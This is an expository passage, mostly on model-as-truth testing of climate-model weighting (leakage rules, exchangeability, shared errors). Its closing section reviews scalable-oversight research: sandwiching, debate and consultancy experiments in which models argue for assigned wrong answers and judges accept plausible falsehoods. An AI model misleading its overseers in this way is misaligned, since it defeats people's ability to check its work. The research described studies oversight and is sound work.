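Using several stand-ins makes it harder for a network to pass by luck. A network that always projected moderate warming might do well on MPI-ESM without having learned anything from its past, but it would project too little warming for CESM2 and too much for GISS ModelE2. Since only CESM2 is compulsory, a network that always projects strong warming could still meet the requirement. CESM2's climate sensitivity is also just above the range of 2 to 5 K that the IPCC considers very likely, and Watson-Parris and colleagues cite research that traces this partly to faults in how the model represents clouds. CESM2 is therefore a demanding test of extrapolation, but a less realistic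 stand-in than the two optional models.

Entrants must submit at least three runs and preferably ten, and the benchmark scores them with a version of the CRPS called the fair CRPS. For runs $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ and outcome *y*, it is

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{fair}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}|x_i - x_j|$$

The second sum counts each pair of runs once. The ordinary estimate divides this sum by $M^2$, which produces the small-ensemble penalty described earlier (33% for three runs and 10% for ten). Dividing by $M(M-1)$ instead removes the penalty, so submitting more runs does not by itself improve an entrant's expected score.

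Another part of the benchmark tests internal variability. Entrants produce a large ensemble, which the benchmark compares with many runs of the CESM model to check whether the ensemble's runs differ from one another by the right amount and in the right places. A network that had learned only the average response to emissions would produce nearly identical runs, even if its central projection were accurate.

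The scores mean little if information about the withheld future reaches a network before the test, which machine-learning researchers call leakage. Watson-Parris and colleagues forbid developers to use three kinds of data:

- observations from 2015 onwards, including reconstructions such as ERA5 for those years;
- the daily output of the three stand-ins under the 4.5 W/m² scenario;
- the withheld measurements of ancient climates, which serve another part of the benchmark.

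Emulators trained on other models' projections, such as Immorlano and colleagues' networks, may also enter. Their developers must not have used the three stand-ins' output for the test period. Information can also leak through the observations that modelling centres have in common. If a centre set up its model using data from 2018, a network trained on that model's output could pick up information about the reserved years without being trained on any measurements from them. Any climate model used for training must therefore have been initialised before the test period begins.

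Developers must declare their training data and procedures in a model card and attest that they used none of the forbidden data. The benchmark lists entries that break the rules separately as "non-conforming". Watson-Parris and colleagues also encourage developers to withhold a random decade before 2015 from training, to see how much the scores drop on those years.

This arrangement relies on trust, because the names, climate sensitivities and projections of the models treated as the truth are all public. A developer could follow every rule and still prefer a design that happens to project as much warming as CESM2 does. In O'Reilly and colleagues' blind test, by contrast, the groups did not know which simulation they were adjusting.

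The rules also cover only the three stand-ins, not related models. CESM2's atmosphere model comes from the same American family as those of NorESM2-MM, CMCC-CM2-SR5 and TaiESM1, so an emulator could train on those three models' projections before the test without breaking the rules. Immorlano and colleagues found opposite errors for two of these models, which suggests that the advantage might be small. Requiring developers to leave out whole families would remove the doubt but reduce the training data.

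## What passing the test shows

The rotation measures how well a method predicts one climate model from the others. To treat the result as evidence about the real climate, researchers have to assume something about how reality relates to the models. The simplest assumption that works is that reality and the models are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are swapped. *Posterior Belief Assessment* (2015) illustrates exchangeability with flips of a single coin. Someone who judges the flips exchangeable has the same expectation for every flip and can use past flips to learn about the next one.

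For climate, the exchangeable objects are whole histories. Let $Z_k$ be the past and future of model *k* together, and $Z_0$ the past and future of the real climate. Let $s_k$ be the score when a method predicts model *k* from the other *M* − 1 models, and $s_0$ the score when it predicts the real climate from those same *M* − 1 models. If $Z_0, Z_1, \ldots, Z_M$ are exchangeable, then swapping reality with model *k* leaves every probability unchanged, so $s_0$ and $s_k$ have the same expected value. This is true for every *k*, and therefore

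$$E\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}s_k\right]=E[s_0]$$

The average score in the rotation is then an unbiased estimate of the method's expected score in reality, provided researchers have not tuned the method on the same stand-ins.

The equation holds only on average. The real climate will produce one score, and weighting made the prediction worse for some stand-ins even when the average gain was large. The average also doesn't take into account observations of the real climate. In the four-model example, if the observed past warming were 0.9 K, halfway between B and C, the most relevant rounds would be those with B and C as the truth, where the errors were only 0.12 and 0.23 K. Two rounds are too few to estimate an error from, so researchers normally use them all.

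The test also differs from the real application in two smaller ways. First, the real application uses all *M* models, one more than the test. Ben Bouallegue, Ferro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* that a forecast's score depends on the number of members. For equally weighted, independent models, the difference is about 7% with four models and under 0.1% with 33, by the CRPS formula given earlier. Second, real measurements contain errors, while pseudo-observations are exact unless researchers add noise to them.

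### Two pictures of an ensemble

Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, contrast two pictures of how models scatter in relation to the truth. In the truth-centred picture, each model is a sample from a distribution centred on the truth. In the statistically indistinguishable picture, the truth comes from the same distribution as the models, so it is probably within their range but need not be at the centre. Reality is exchangeable with the models only in this second picture. The two pictures are the cases *b* = 0 and *b* = *s* in the earlier calculation of distances.

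The truth-centred and indistinguishable pictures imply very different ranges from the same ensemble. Suppose 20 models are sorted by climate sensitivity. In the truth-centred picture, each model is equally likely to be above or below the truth, independently of the others, like 20 coin flips. There is then an 88% chance that at least seven models are below the truth and at least seven above, which puts the truth between the seventh lowest and seventh highest models. In the indistinguishable picture, the truth is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 gaps the models create, counting the two open ends. A range with about 90% probability then has to stretch from the lowest model to the highest, which covers 19 of the 21 gaps.

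Annan did this calculation for CMIP3, an earlier round of the intercomparison, in the blog post *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble* (2010). The truth-centred picture gave a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 2.7 to 3.4 °C, which he considers absurdly narrow, while the indistinguishable picture gave 2.1 to 4.4 °C. He also objects that, if the models scattered around the truth, modellers could get nearly perfect predictions by building more models and averaging them, without learning anything new about the climate.

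The evidence from observations also counts against the truth-centred picture. Measurements routinely lie some way from the ensemble average, which soon stops improving as models are added. One reader of Annan's post objected that the two would differ even if the picture were right, because averaging removes chance variation from the models but not from the measurements. Annan replied that his data were long-term averages, in which chance variation is small compared with the models' errors.

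Annan and Hargreaves tested the indistinguishable picture with a rank histogram, which forecasters use to check ensembles. They counted how many models fell below the observed value at each place and plotted how often each count occurred. If the observations behave like one more model, every count should be about equally common. The histograms for surface temperature, rainfall and air pressure were close to flat. They had a small but statistically significant dome shape, because the observations were near the middle of the ensemble slightly too often. The models' spread was therefore a little too wide, contrary to a common worry that it was too narrow.

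Annan explains how the truth could be a typical member of an ensemble. Modellers make many decisions based on honest but uncertain beliefs about the climate. If their uncertainty is about as large as their errors, the truth will be typical of the resulting models, even if the modellers' beliefs are biased on average. This condition is hard to meet because it requires modellers to disagree about the things they get wrong.

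The histograms do not show that this condition holds for projections. Knutti and others, in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2010), raised the concern that scientists use the same data sets to develop, evaluate and weight models. Tuning models to those data would pull them towards the observations, which might also explain the dome. Hargreaves (2011) acknowledged that an ensemble's reliability for the modern climate does not establish how reliable its projections are. The evidence therefore favours the indistinguishable picture over the truth-centred one for today's climate, but does not show whether either applies to the climate of 2090.

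### Why equal weighting always looks well calibrated

The rank histogram in a leave-one-out test differs from Annan and Hargreaves' histogram because it ranks a model instead of the observations. For an equally weighted ensemble, the leave-one-out histogram carries no information, as a short proof shows.

Suppose the *M* models all give different values for one quantity, such as global warming by 2100. When the *k*-th lowest model is the truth, exactly *k* − 1 of the others lie below it. As *k* runs from 1 to *M*, each count from 0 to *M* − 1 occurs exactly once, so the histogram is flat, with *M* bars of equal height.

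This argument does not involve the real climate, so the histogram stays flat even if the Earth's warming falls outside the range of all the models. The range of the remaining models contains the withheld value in exactly *M* − 2 of the *M* rounds, which is 94% for 33 models. A perfectly reliable ensemble of 32 models would have the same expected coverage.

Adding variables or places does not make the test more informative. In each map cell the models still take every rank once, so the histogram stays flat after pooling thousands of cells.

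The proof fails when the model treated as the truth comes from outside the ensemble, which is why O'Reilly and colleagues could find overconfidence in their blind test. It also fails for weighted ensembles, because the weights change from round to round. The coverage check that Knutti and colleagues used to set $\sigma_D$ can therefore show that the weights have made the range narrower than the differences between models justify, but not that those differences were too small to begin with.

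### Errors that every model shares

Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, find neither picture satisfactory because both omit the errors common to all models. These errors arise because modelling centres share incomplete knowledge and face similar limits on computing.

Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, proposed a weaker assumption. The models are exchangeable with one another, and reality is coexchangeable with them, meaning that it has the same relationship to every model without being one of them. *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) sets out the equations. For a single quantity, in the simplest case, they are

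$$x_i = m + r_i \qquad\qquad y = m + u$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of model *i*, *m* is a representative value that all the models share, and $r_i$ is model *i*'s departure from *m*. The real value is *y*, and *u* is the difference between *y* and *m*. Sansom and colleagues assume that the typical size of *u* is κ times the typical size of the $r_i$. Setting κ = 1 treats reality as another model, and larger values allow for errors that the models have in common.

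The rotation only compares models with each other, so *m* cancels out and *u* does not appear. With 33 equally weighted models whose departures have a typical size *s*, the expected errors of the central estimate are as follows.

| κ | RMSE in the rotation | RMSE for the real climate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (truth-centred) | 1.02*s* | 0.17*s* |
| 1 (exchangeable) | 1.02*s* | 1.02*s* |
| 1.5 | 1.02*s* | 1.51*s* |
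| 2 | 1.02*s* | 2.01*s* |

The rotation gives the right answer only at κ = 1, and its results don't show which row applies. Sansom and colleagues say that nobody can estimate the future discrepancy from data, because there are no observations of the future, and that separating even the past discrepancy from chance would take an extremely long record. They therefore treat κ as a judgement. In slides on the method, Rougier counts it as an advantage that researchers have to state how they think the ensemble relates to the actual climate.

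The model-as-truth test can miss an error that all the models share, as the four-model example shows. With an observed past warming of 0.9 K and the width of 0.2 K, models B and C each get 44% of the weight, A and D get 6% each, and the weighted projection is 2.0 K. If all four models lack a feedback that will add 1 K of warming later in the century, and the projection is otherwise exactly right, the Earth will warm by 3.0 K, more than any of the models, and the error will be 1.0 K. The RMSE from the test is still 0.46 K, because the models standing in for the truth lack the feedback too.

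A shared error of this kind also shrinks the benefit of weighting. If researchers could add the missing 1 K to each stand-in's withheld future, the RMSE would be 1.20 K with equal weights and 1.12 K with the method's weights. Weighting would then reduce the RMSE by 7%, instead of the 32% measured in the test. So when the shared error is unrelated to the past, the test can rank two methods correctly and still badly overstate the accuracy of both.

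The ranking itself can be wrong if the missing process has also affected the observed record. Suppose that a temporary ocean pattern, which none of the models reproduces, has reduced the observed past warming from 0.9 K to 0.7 K, and that the extra 1 K still arrives later. The method then gives more weight to the cooler models and projects 1.7 K, an error of 1.3 K. The plain average of the four models is 2.05 K, an error of 0.95 K, so a method that passed the test has made the projection worse. The models' error in the eastern Pacific, mentioned earlier, may be a real example.

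Sansom and colleagues' equations for emergent constraints include a slope, β, that relates a model's past climate to its future climate. They can estimate β from the models, but must assume that it also applies to the Earth. They prefer to call the pattern an "emergent relationship" and to use "constraint" only when there is a physical reason to expect it in the real system. One such case is the Arctic, where models that start with different amounts of sea ice warm by different amounts, because ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it. A good score in a rotation shows that a relationship holds across models, but it can't replace the physical argument for expecting that relationship on Earth.

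Some researchers, including the developers of GCMagicc, have used the errors from a model-as-truth test to widen a projected range. The wider range accounts for differences among models, but not for differences from the real climate that all the models share.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for skill on the real climate. Shared biases, especially those that affect projections, make the models agree more closely with one another than with the Earth. A method can exploit that agreement in the test, but it loses this advantage when applied to the real climate.

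A method that fails the test could still succeed in reality, by luck or because the stand-ins were poor substitutes for the real climate, so passing is not strictly necessary. If the truth-centred picture were right, a method like REA, which favours models near the average, would score worse in the rotation than it deserves. Likewise, failure on very hot stand-ins may be weak evidence about how a method would perform on an Earth of moderate sensitivity. Failure still removes the grounds for trusting the method, because it could not use the past to improve its prediction of the future even with exact pseudo-observations and a truth that came from the same kind of program as the ensemble. Anyone who wants to use it anyway has to explain why the real climate should be easier to predict.

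The test is therefore mostly useful for ruling out methods that fail it. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, weighting or selecting models is essentially a calibration exercise, and the outcome can be very sensitive to the details. In the subset search by Herger and colleagues, the chosen models changed with the variable, the observational data set, and whether the researchers corrected the models' biases before or after choosing. Abramowitz and colleagues also give examples of published work that assumed a link without checking it, such as that a good match to today's seasonal climate constrains climate sensitivity. A rotation can test an assumption like that with little effort.

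The usual alternative to a bad method is the plain average, which does no harm of its own. Sansom and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Weigel and others, which found that projections can be less reliable with weights that misrepresent the models' skill than with equal weights. Catching such weights is worthwhile, even though passing the test does not show that a method is right. The European rainfall adjustments are the clearest example so far.

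### What the models are a sample of

Philosophers of science have raised a more basic difficulty, which is that an ensemble of opportunity may not represent the possibilities well enough for an average over stand-ins to be informative about reality. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, say that a good ensemble should follow a systematic sampling scheme, cover the full range of possibilities and have independent members. CMIP meets none of these requirements. Each centre submits the model it considers best, so the result is what the philosopher Wendy Parker calls "a collection of best guesses". Such a collection contains few unlikely but plausible outcomes, so the rotation seldom tests a method on a climate that nobody expects.

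Parker argues that it is hard even to define the set of models a test should sample. When researchers vary the numerical settings of one model, the possibilities are a range of numbers, which they can sample systematically. When they use different models, the possibilities are all the programs that might adequately represent the climate, and no one knows how to list these or what a fair sample would look like. So it isn't clear what population an average over 33 models treated as the truth describes.

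Jebeile and Crucifix consider two ways of thinking about that population. On one view, models are combinations of interchangeable parts. EC-Earth, for example, joins an atmosphere model from a European forecasting centre to an ocean model from France and a sea-ice model from Belgium, and researchers could in principle swap each part for an alternative and sample the combinations. In practice, freshly assembled models often simulate the climate poorly, and scientists have to judge which ones to reject. On the other view, a model is a record of the judgements its builders made over many years, and an ensemble is a sample of expert opinion. A model-as-truth test then has a fairly clear meaning. It checks whether the other teams' models, together with the method, would give the right answer if one team's judgements were correct. It does not cover the case in which all the teams are wrong in the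 same way. Pirtle (2010) makes the related point that agreement between models is evidence only to the extent that the models are independent.

In a passage that Jebeile and Crucifix quote, Parker writes that "adequacy (not perfection) is all that is really needed", and that today's models may be adequate for some predictive purposes. A model that represents clouds poorly might still be good enough for estimating how much warmer Europe's summers will be in 2050, but not for estimating European rainfall. Passing a model-as-truth test therefore supports using a method for the variable, region and period tested, but not in general, as the contrast between European temperature and rainfall showed. Adequacy for a purpose still depends on how the models relate to the Earth, and if they all lack a feedback that matters for that purpose, comparing them with each other cannot reveal it.

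Jebeile and Crucifix suggest deliberately building ensembles from contradictory but equally defensible representations, for instance by including each of the main numerical schemes for solving the equations. Treating each model in such an ensemble as the truth in turn would be a harder and more informative test, because the models would differ in ways that those in present ensembles may not. The ensemble would still contain only ideas that modellers already have.

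### Checks against real data

Only a comparison with something outside the ensemble can expose a shared error. Some of these comparisons do not need an outcome. In ClimateBench v2.0, every model must first meet physical requirements, such as a balanced energy budget and a realistic cooling effect from aerosols. Watson-Parris and colleagues set the thresholds from physical reasoning and observations, without tuning them to CMIP6. Many of the 60 CMIP6 models they tested failed, and several of the failures reflect known faults in current models. These checks can catch a fault that most models share, but they do not show how much it affects warming in 2050.

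Past climates are a stronger test because the truth comes from the real Earth instead of a model. ClimateBench v2.0 uses three of them: the last interglacial period, 127,000 years ago; the coldest part of the last ice age, 21,000 years ago; and a period 6,000 years ago. These climates differed from today's by more than any change in the instrumental record. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite evidence that models with a climate sensitivity above 5 °C or below 2 °C produce past climates that conflict with the geological record. That evidence is also a reason to give less weight to a method's results when the model treated as the truth warms very strongly.

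Past climates provide few test cases, and the data are imperfect. Researchers reconstruct ancient temperatures indirectly, from evidence such as sediments and ice. Changes in the Earth's orbit and ice sheets drove much of the difference between those climates and today's, so a method may handle those influences well and still fail for a rapid rise in carbon dioxide. Few modelling centres simulate past climates, and when Hargreaves examined whether an ensemble of these simulations was reliable, the ensemble was too small to produce statistically significant results.

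Researchers can test prediction directly by comparing a projection published decades ago with what happened since, as Hausfather and others did in 2020. No information from the outcome could have leaked into the model. But Watson-Parris and colleagues observe that by the time such a check is possible, newer models have replaced the ones being tested. To test a weighting method this way, and not just the models, researchers would have to weight an old ensemble using only the measurements available at the time, then score it on the decades since. That would give one outcome per quantity, whereas treating each model in turn as the truth gives 30 or more.

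The record since 2014 is unusual because it can test models that are still in use. Watson-Parris and colleagues estimated how much it might reveal about the middle of the century by extending the calculation mentioned earlier. In that calculation, they treated the Norwegian CMIP6 model NorESM2-LM as the truth and fitted a simple climate model to its temperatures up to 2014. They then added NorESM2-LM's temperatures for 2015 to 2025, fitted the simple model again, and compared the two resulting distributions for the warming between 1990–2020 and 2041–2050.

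The extra 11 years largely removed the ambiguity between climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling that remained in the record up to 2014. They cut the variance of the projected warming by 42% to 54%, depending on which of three NorESM2-LM runs was treated as the truth. Because variance is a squared quantity, the projected range would narrow by less, about a quarter to a third. The extra years also moved the centre of the distribution to the model's true response.

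Nearly all of the information came from how warm the decade was compared with earlier years. The trend within the decade added little, because a trend over so short a period is mostly chance. A single number of this kind can be used to reject a model but not to rank models that are all consistent with it, so Watson-Parris and colleagues use it as a falsification test. Their working hypothesis is that models that score well on the recent record also give accurate projections for 2050.

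The estimate of how much the recent decade can reveal comes from a model-as-truth test that used only one model as the truth. It covers only global temperature and includes only two sources of uncertainty. If both the simple model and NorESM2-LM misrepresent how the Earth responds to falling aerosol emissions, observations from the real decade will narrow the range by less than half, or move it in the wrong direction.

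Observations from the real decade can still reveal errors that a rotation cannot. If every CMIP6 model lacked a feedback that was already adding a few tenths of a degree, observed warming since 2014 would exceed the models' projections, and researchers would have reason to look for the cause. The feedback in the four-model example would go undetected if it had added only a few hundredths of a degree by 2025, because chance variation between decades can be that large.

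## Testing AI oversight with a hidden expert answer key

To test an oversight method, researchers need tasks whose right answers they know but the overseers do not. One way to get them is to choose tasks that experts can judge and have only non-experts supervise the AI. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure and ran a small experiment with it.

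### How sandwiching works

The design has three roles:

- The non-experts understand the task and want the model to do it well, but they can't do it reliably or judge the model's work without help.
- The model has most of the knowledge the task needs, but doesn't use it reliably when someone simply asks.
- The experts can do the task and judge it. They stay out of the experiment until the end.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice. A large language model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. A group of non-clinicians tries to get only sound advice out of it without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. They might, for instance, put the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. The procedure has two loops, one inside the other:

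1. The non-experts apply the oversight method to the model. They may not use anything the experts have supplied.
2. They adjust the model or their way of questioning it until they are convinced that it does the task well. This ends the inner loop.
3. The experts grade the result and compare it with what a model achieves under their own careful supervision.
4. The researchers revise the method and go back to step 1. This is the outer loop.

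The goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, on many kinds of task, without feedback from step 3, because nobody could carry out step 3 on a task too hard for any expert. As with tuned climate weights, a method that has been revised many times needs a final test on tasks that were not used in the revisions.

A convenient summary of such a test is the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the method closes:

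$$G = \frac{a_{\text{helped}} - a_{\text{unhelped}}}{a_{\text{expert}} - a_{\text{unhelped}}}$$

Here each *a* is an accuracy. *G* is 0 if the method doesn't help and 1 if it brings non-experts up to the level of experts. It is much like the skill score in the climate tests.

### The 2022 experiment

The experiment by Bowman and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because it used a 2022 chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (adjustable values). They chose the simplest oversight method they could think of, letting people talk to the model. They also relaxed the design by having participants question the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of live experts.

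The study used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU's questions come largely from practice exams, from high school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model, which had the whole story, to find the relevant passages. The difficulty in QuALITY was therefore a lack of time, and only MMLU tested people who lacked expertise.

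Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have favoured working without help. The table gives the accuracies. The votes combine four people's answers, weighted by confidence.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
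| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat the model's best setting by about 10 percentage points on both tasks, and they beat their own unhelped scores by more. With only 100 questions, chance can shift a score by about 4 points. When the participants' votes are compared with the expert estimates, which also describe groups of people, the model's help closed 50% of the gap on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure is rough because the 90% expert score is the benchmark makers' estimate of how a committee of experts would do, not a measurement.

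According to their notes, participants learned on MMLU to trust the model on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and then looked them up in the story.

Help from the model also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, above their accuracy of 75%. The vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. The researchers conclude that the method is not good enough for high-stakes use.

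Two other choices make the result look better than a strict test would. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers would have to judge their method's reliability without that feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the questions. The researchers also dropped one participant from each task who outscored the model when working alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Keeping them would have broken the premise that the overseers know less than the model, but dropping them left only four people per task and removed the people the model was least likely to help.

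MMLU hardly met the premise, because the model, when asked directly, scored exactly as well as an unaided person. Tasks on which a model scores clearly between two groups of people are hard to find, and the next model may already score too high.

### Hiding information instead of expertise

Researchers can create the gap themselves by withholding information from overseers who could otherwise do the task. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did this with the QuALITY stories. Judges had to choose between the correct answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, without seeing the story. They got help from language models that had read it, in one of two forms:

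- In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and each sees what the other argued in earlier rounds.
- In a consultancy, one model argues for an answer that the researchers have assigned to it, and the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

The models could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Judges, some of them people and others language models, were told to trust only verified quotations. Transcripts had the same word limit in both forms.

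| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge who has the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. For the language-model judges, debate closed 62% of the gap to a judge with the story, and consultancy closed 13%. Human judges did better with both, and debate closed at most 97% of their gap. This is an upper limit because the 89% score for readers with the story comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expect that readers would score higher on the questions they selected. They kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly.

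They restricted the use of the answer key more strictly than the 2022 experiment had. They kept 21 of 30 human judges, selecting them by how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their choices, not by how often they were right. Judges got no feedback on their answers after the initial training.

Khan and colleagues also tested more persuasive models by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. In debates, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasion helped the side with the correct answer more than its opponent. Verdicts got worse in consultancies, where a misleading consultant has no opponent to quote the passage that refutes it. The researchers read the transcripts behind the human judges' mistakes. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge failed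 to get the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In debates, it was a weak argument from the side that was right, usually because of a poor choice of quotation.

This matters for tasks without an answer key, because researchers can measure how often a debater wins without knowing who is right. If winning correlates with telling the truth, training models to win could make debates more truthful. But researchers needed an answer key to show that correlation for these stories, and anyone who relies on it elsewhere has to assume it still holds.

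Other debate experiments have had mixed results. Two 2022 studies by Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns between people did not help readers answer hard questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant defended a randomly chosen answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone on reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the debaters and judge had the same information. Much of the gain in the experiment with hidden stories may therefore come from giving the judge missing information, which is easier than helping a judge follow reasoning that is too hard for them.

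The rule that the consultant is wrong half the time also affects the comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states this condition when it reviews the evidence against consultancy.

According to the same 2026 paper, people who use a chatbot are usually in the position of a consultancy judge, because a single model argues for its answer and they decide whether to accept it. But a chatbot is seldom wrong half the time. Suppose judges accept 90% of a consultant's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the consultant is wrong half the time, their accuracy is 75%. If it is wrong 5% of the time, their accuracy rises to 88.5%, but someone who accepted every answer would score 95%. The accuracy measured in the experiment therefore doesn't predict accuracy in use. The share of wrong answers that judges accept is more likely to stay the same in use. Kenton and colleagues also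 measured this share when the models chose which answer to defend, and wrong answers convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

### Steering a model towards a specification

In these experiments the overseer chooses between finished answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) instead tested whether a non-expert can steer a model through a longer piece of work before it goes wrong. The non-expert is a user who wants a particular website but can't describe it in professional detail. The model writes a requirements document, which describes what the site should do and how it should look before anyone writes code. An expert evaluator then scores how well the document matches what the user wanted.

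The method breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each decision, the model asks the user to select or rank a few options, and the user can reply that they don't care or don't know. The model summarises the answers, adjusts the rest of the tree to fit them, and writes the document when no decisions remain open.

The researchers had a language model write a requirements document for each of 37 real websites, and treated that document as the user's true intention. They split it into individual requirements, such as a way to log in, and scored the new document by the share of these it satisfied. They compared the method with a coding tool that wrote the document without asking anything, and with an ordinary free-form chat.

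| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form chat | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree scored highest with all three models. The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues headline is its gain over free-form chat when both use Gemini. Its gain over the coding tool, the stronger alternative with Gemini, is 19%. With Claude the gain is under 4%, small enough that a different set of 37 websites might reverse it. The overall scores are not plain averages of the document's five parts. A plain average gives Gemini 0.40 with chat and 0.53 with the tree, a gain of 31%.

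Language models played most of the human roles, with DeepSeek-R1 as the user and another model as the expert. On 272 test questions, the simulated user gave the same answer as human annotators 68% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. Three different models used as judges agreed on 87% to 90% of their verdicts, but a human expert might not agree with them. One real non-expert also worked through 10 cases, and the score rose as the interaction went on. This is encouraging, but a test with one person can't show how much the results vary between users.

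The arrangement also differs from sandwiching in that the simulated user had the target document, though it was instructed to behave like a non-expert. The answer key was therefore hidden from the model writing the document but not from the overseer. The test measures how well the questions draw out detailed intentions that the user already has. Real users often haven't decided such details, and may not know that they need to.

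Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. When the only training signal was a penalty from the user for questions they didn't care about, the score with GPT-5 writing the document rose from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding grades based on the target document raised it to 0.659. Only the smaller gain is evidence about oversight without experts, because the larger one came from training with the answer key.

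### When no single expert has the answer

Some questions span so many fields that no one person can answer them, but specialists may still rule out some answers. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such exclusions alone.

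Each question has *K* options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the option in that person's field is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one option, which is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones because the choice of specialist was random.

Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *q* the share of its answers that hit an excluded option. A correct answer never hits one. A wrong answer does so with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

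$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A = 1-(K-1)q$$

With four options and *q* = 0.1, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of the share of answers that avoid the excluded option, $\hat{q} = 1 - q$:

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\hat{q}-(K-2)$$

This gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, the same result. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples, but it is noisier than an estimate from ordinary answers. To be equally precise, it needs

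$$n_c = \left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)n_o$$

exclusions in place of $n_o$ correct answers. For four options and an accuracy of 0.7 that is 3.9 times as many. For 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2 it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues checked the formula on standard multiple-choice tests, using 300 exclusions for each (120 for GPQA, a small set of hard science questions). The estimates below are averages of three runs.

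| Test | Accuracy from the full answer key | Estimate from exclusions only | Typical error of one run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 77.0% | 8.0 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 59.5% | 59.2% | 9.4 |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 48.4% | 7.7 |
| Mathematics, step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% | 5.0 |

The averages are close to the full key, but a single run could easily be several points off. The problem was worse when the model had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Exclusions alone gave an accuracy of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary answers. Since one question in *K* yields a confirmed answer anyway, Yin and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of label and giving more weight to the less noisy estimate.

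The researchers generated the exclusions from the known answers, without using specialists. The results therefore confirm the algebra and the size of the sampling error, but they don't show how often real specialists exclude the correct answer. In the four-option example, if a specialist whose field contains the answer fails to recognise it one time in ten, some exclusions remove the correct option, and a model's accuracy appears to be 0.64 when it is 0.70.

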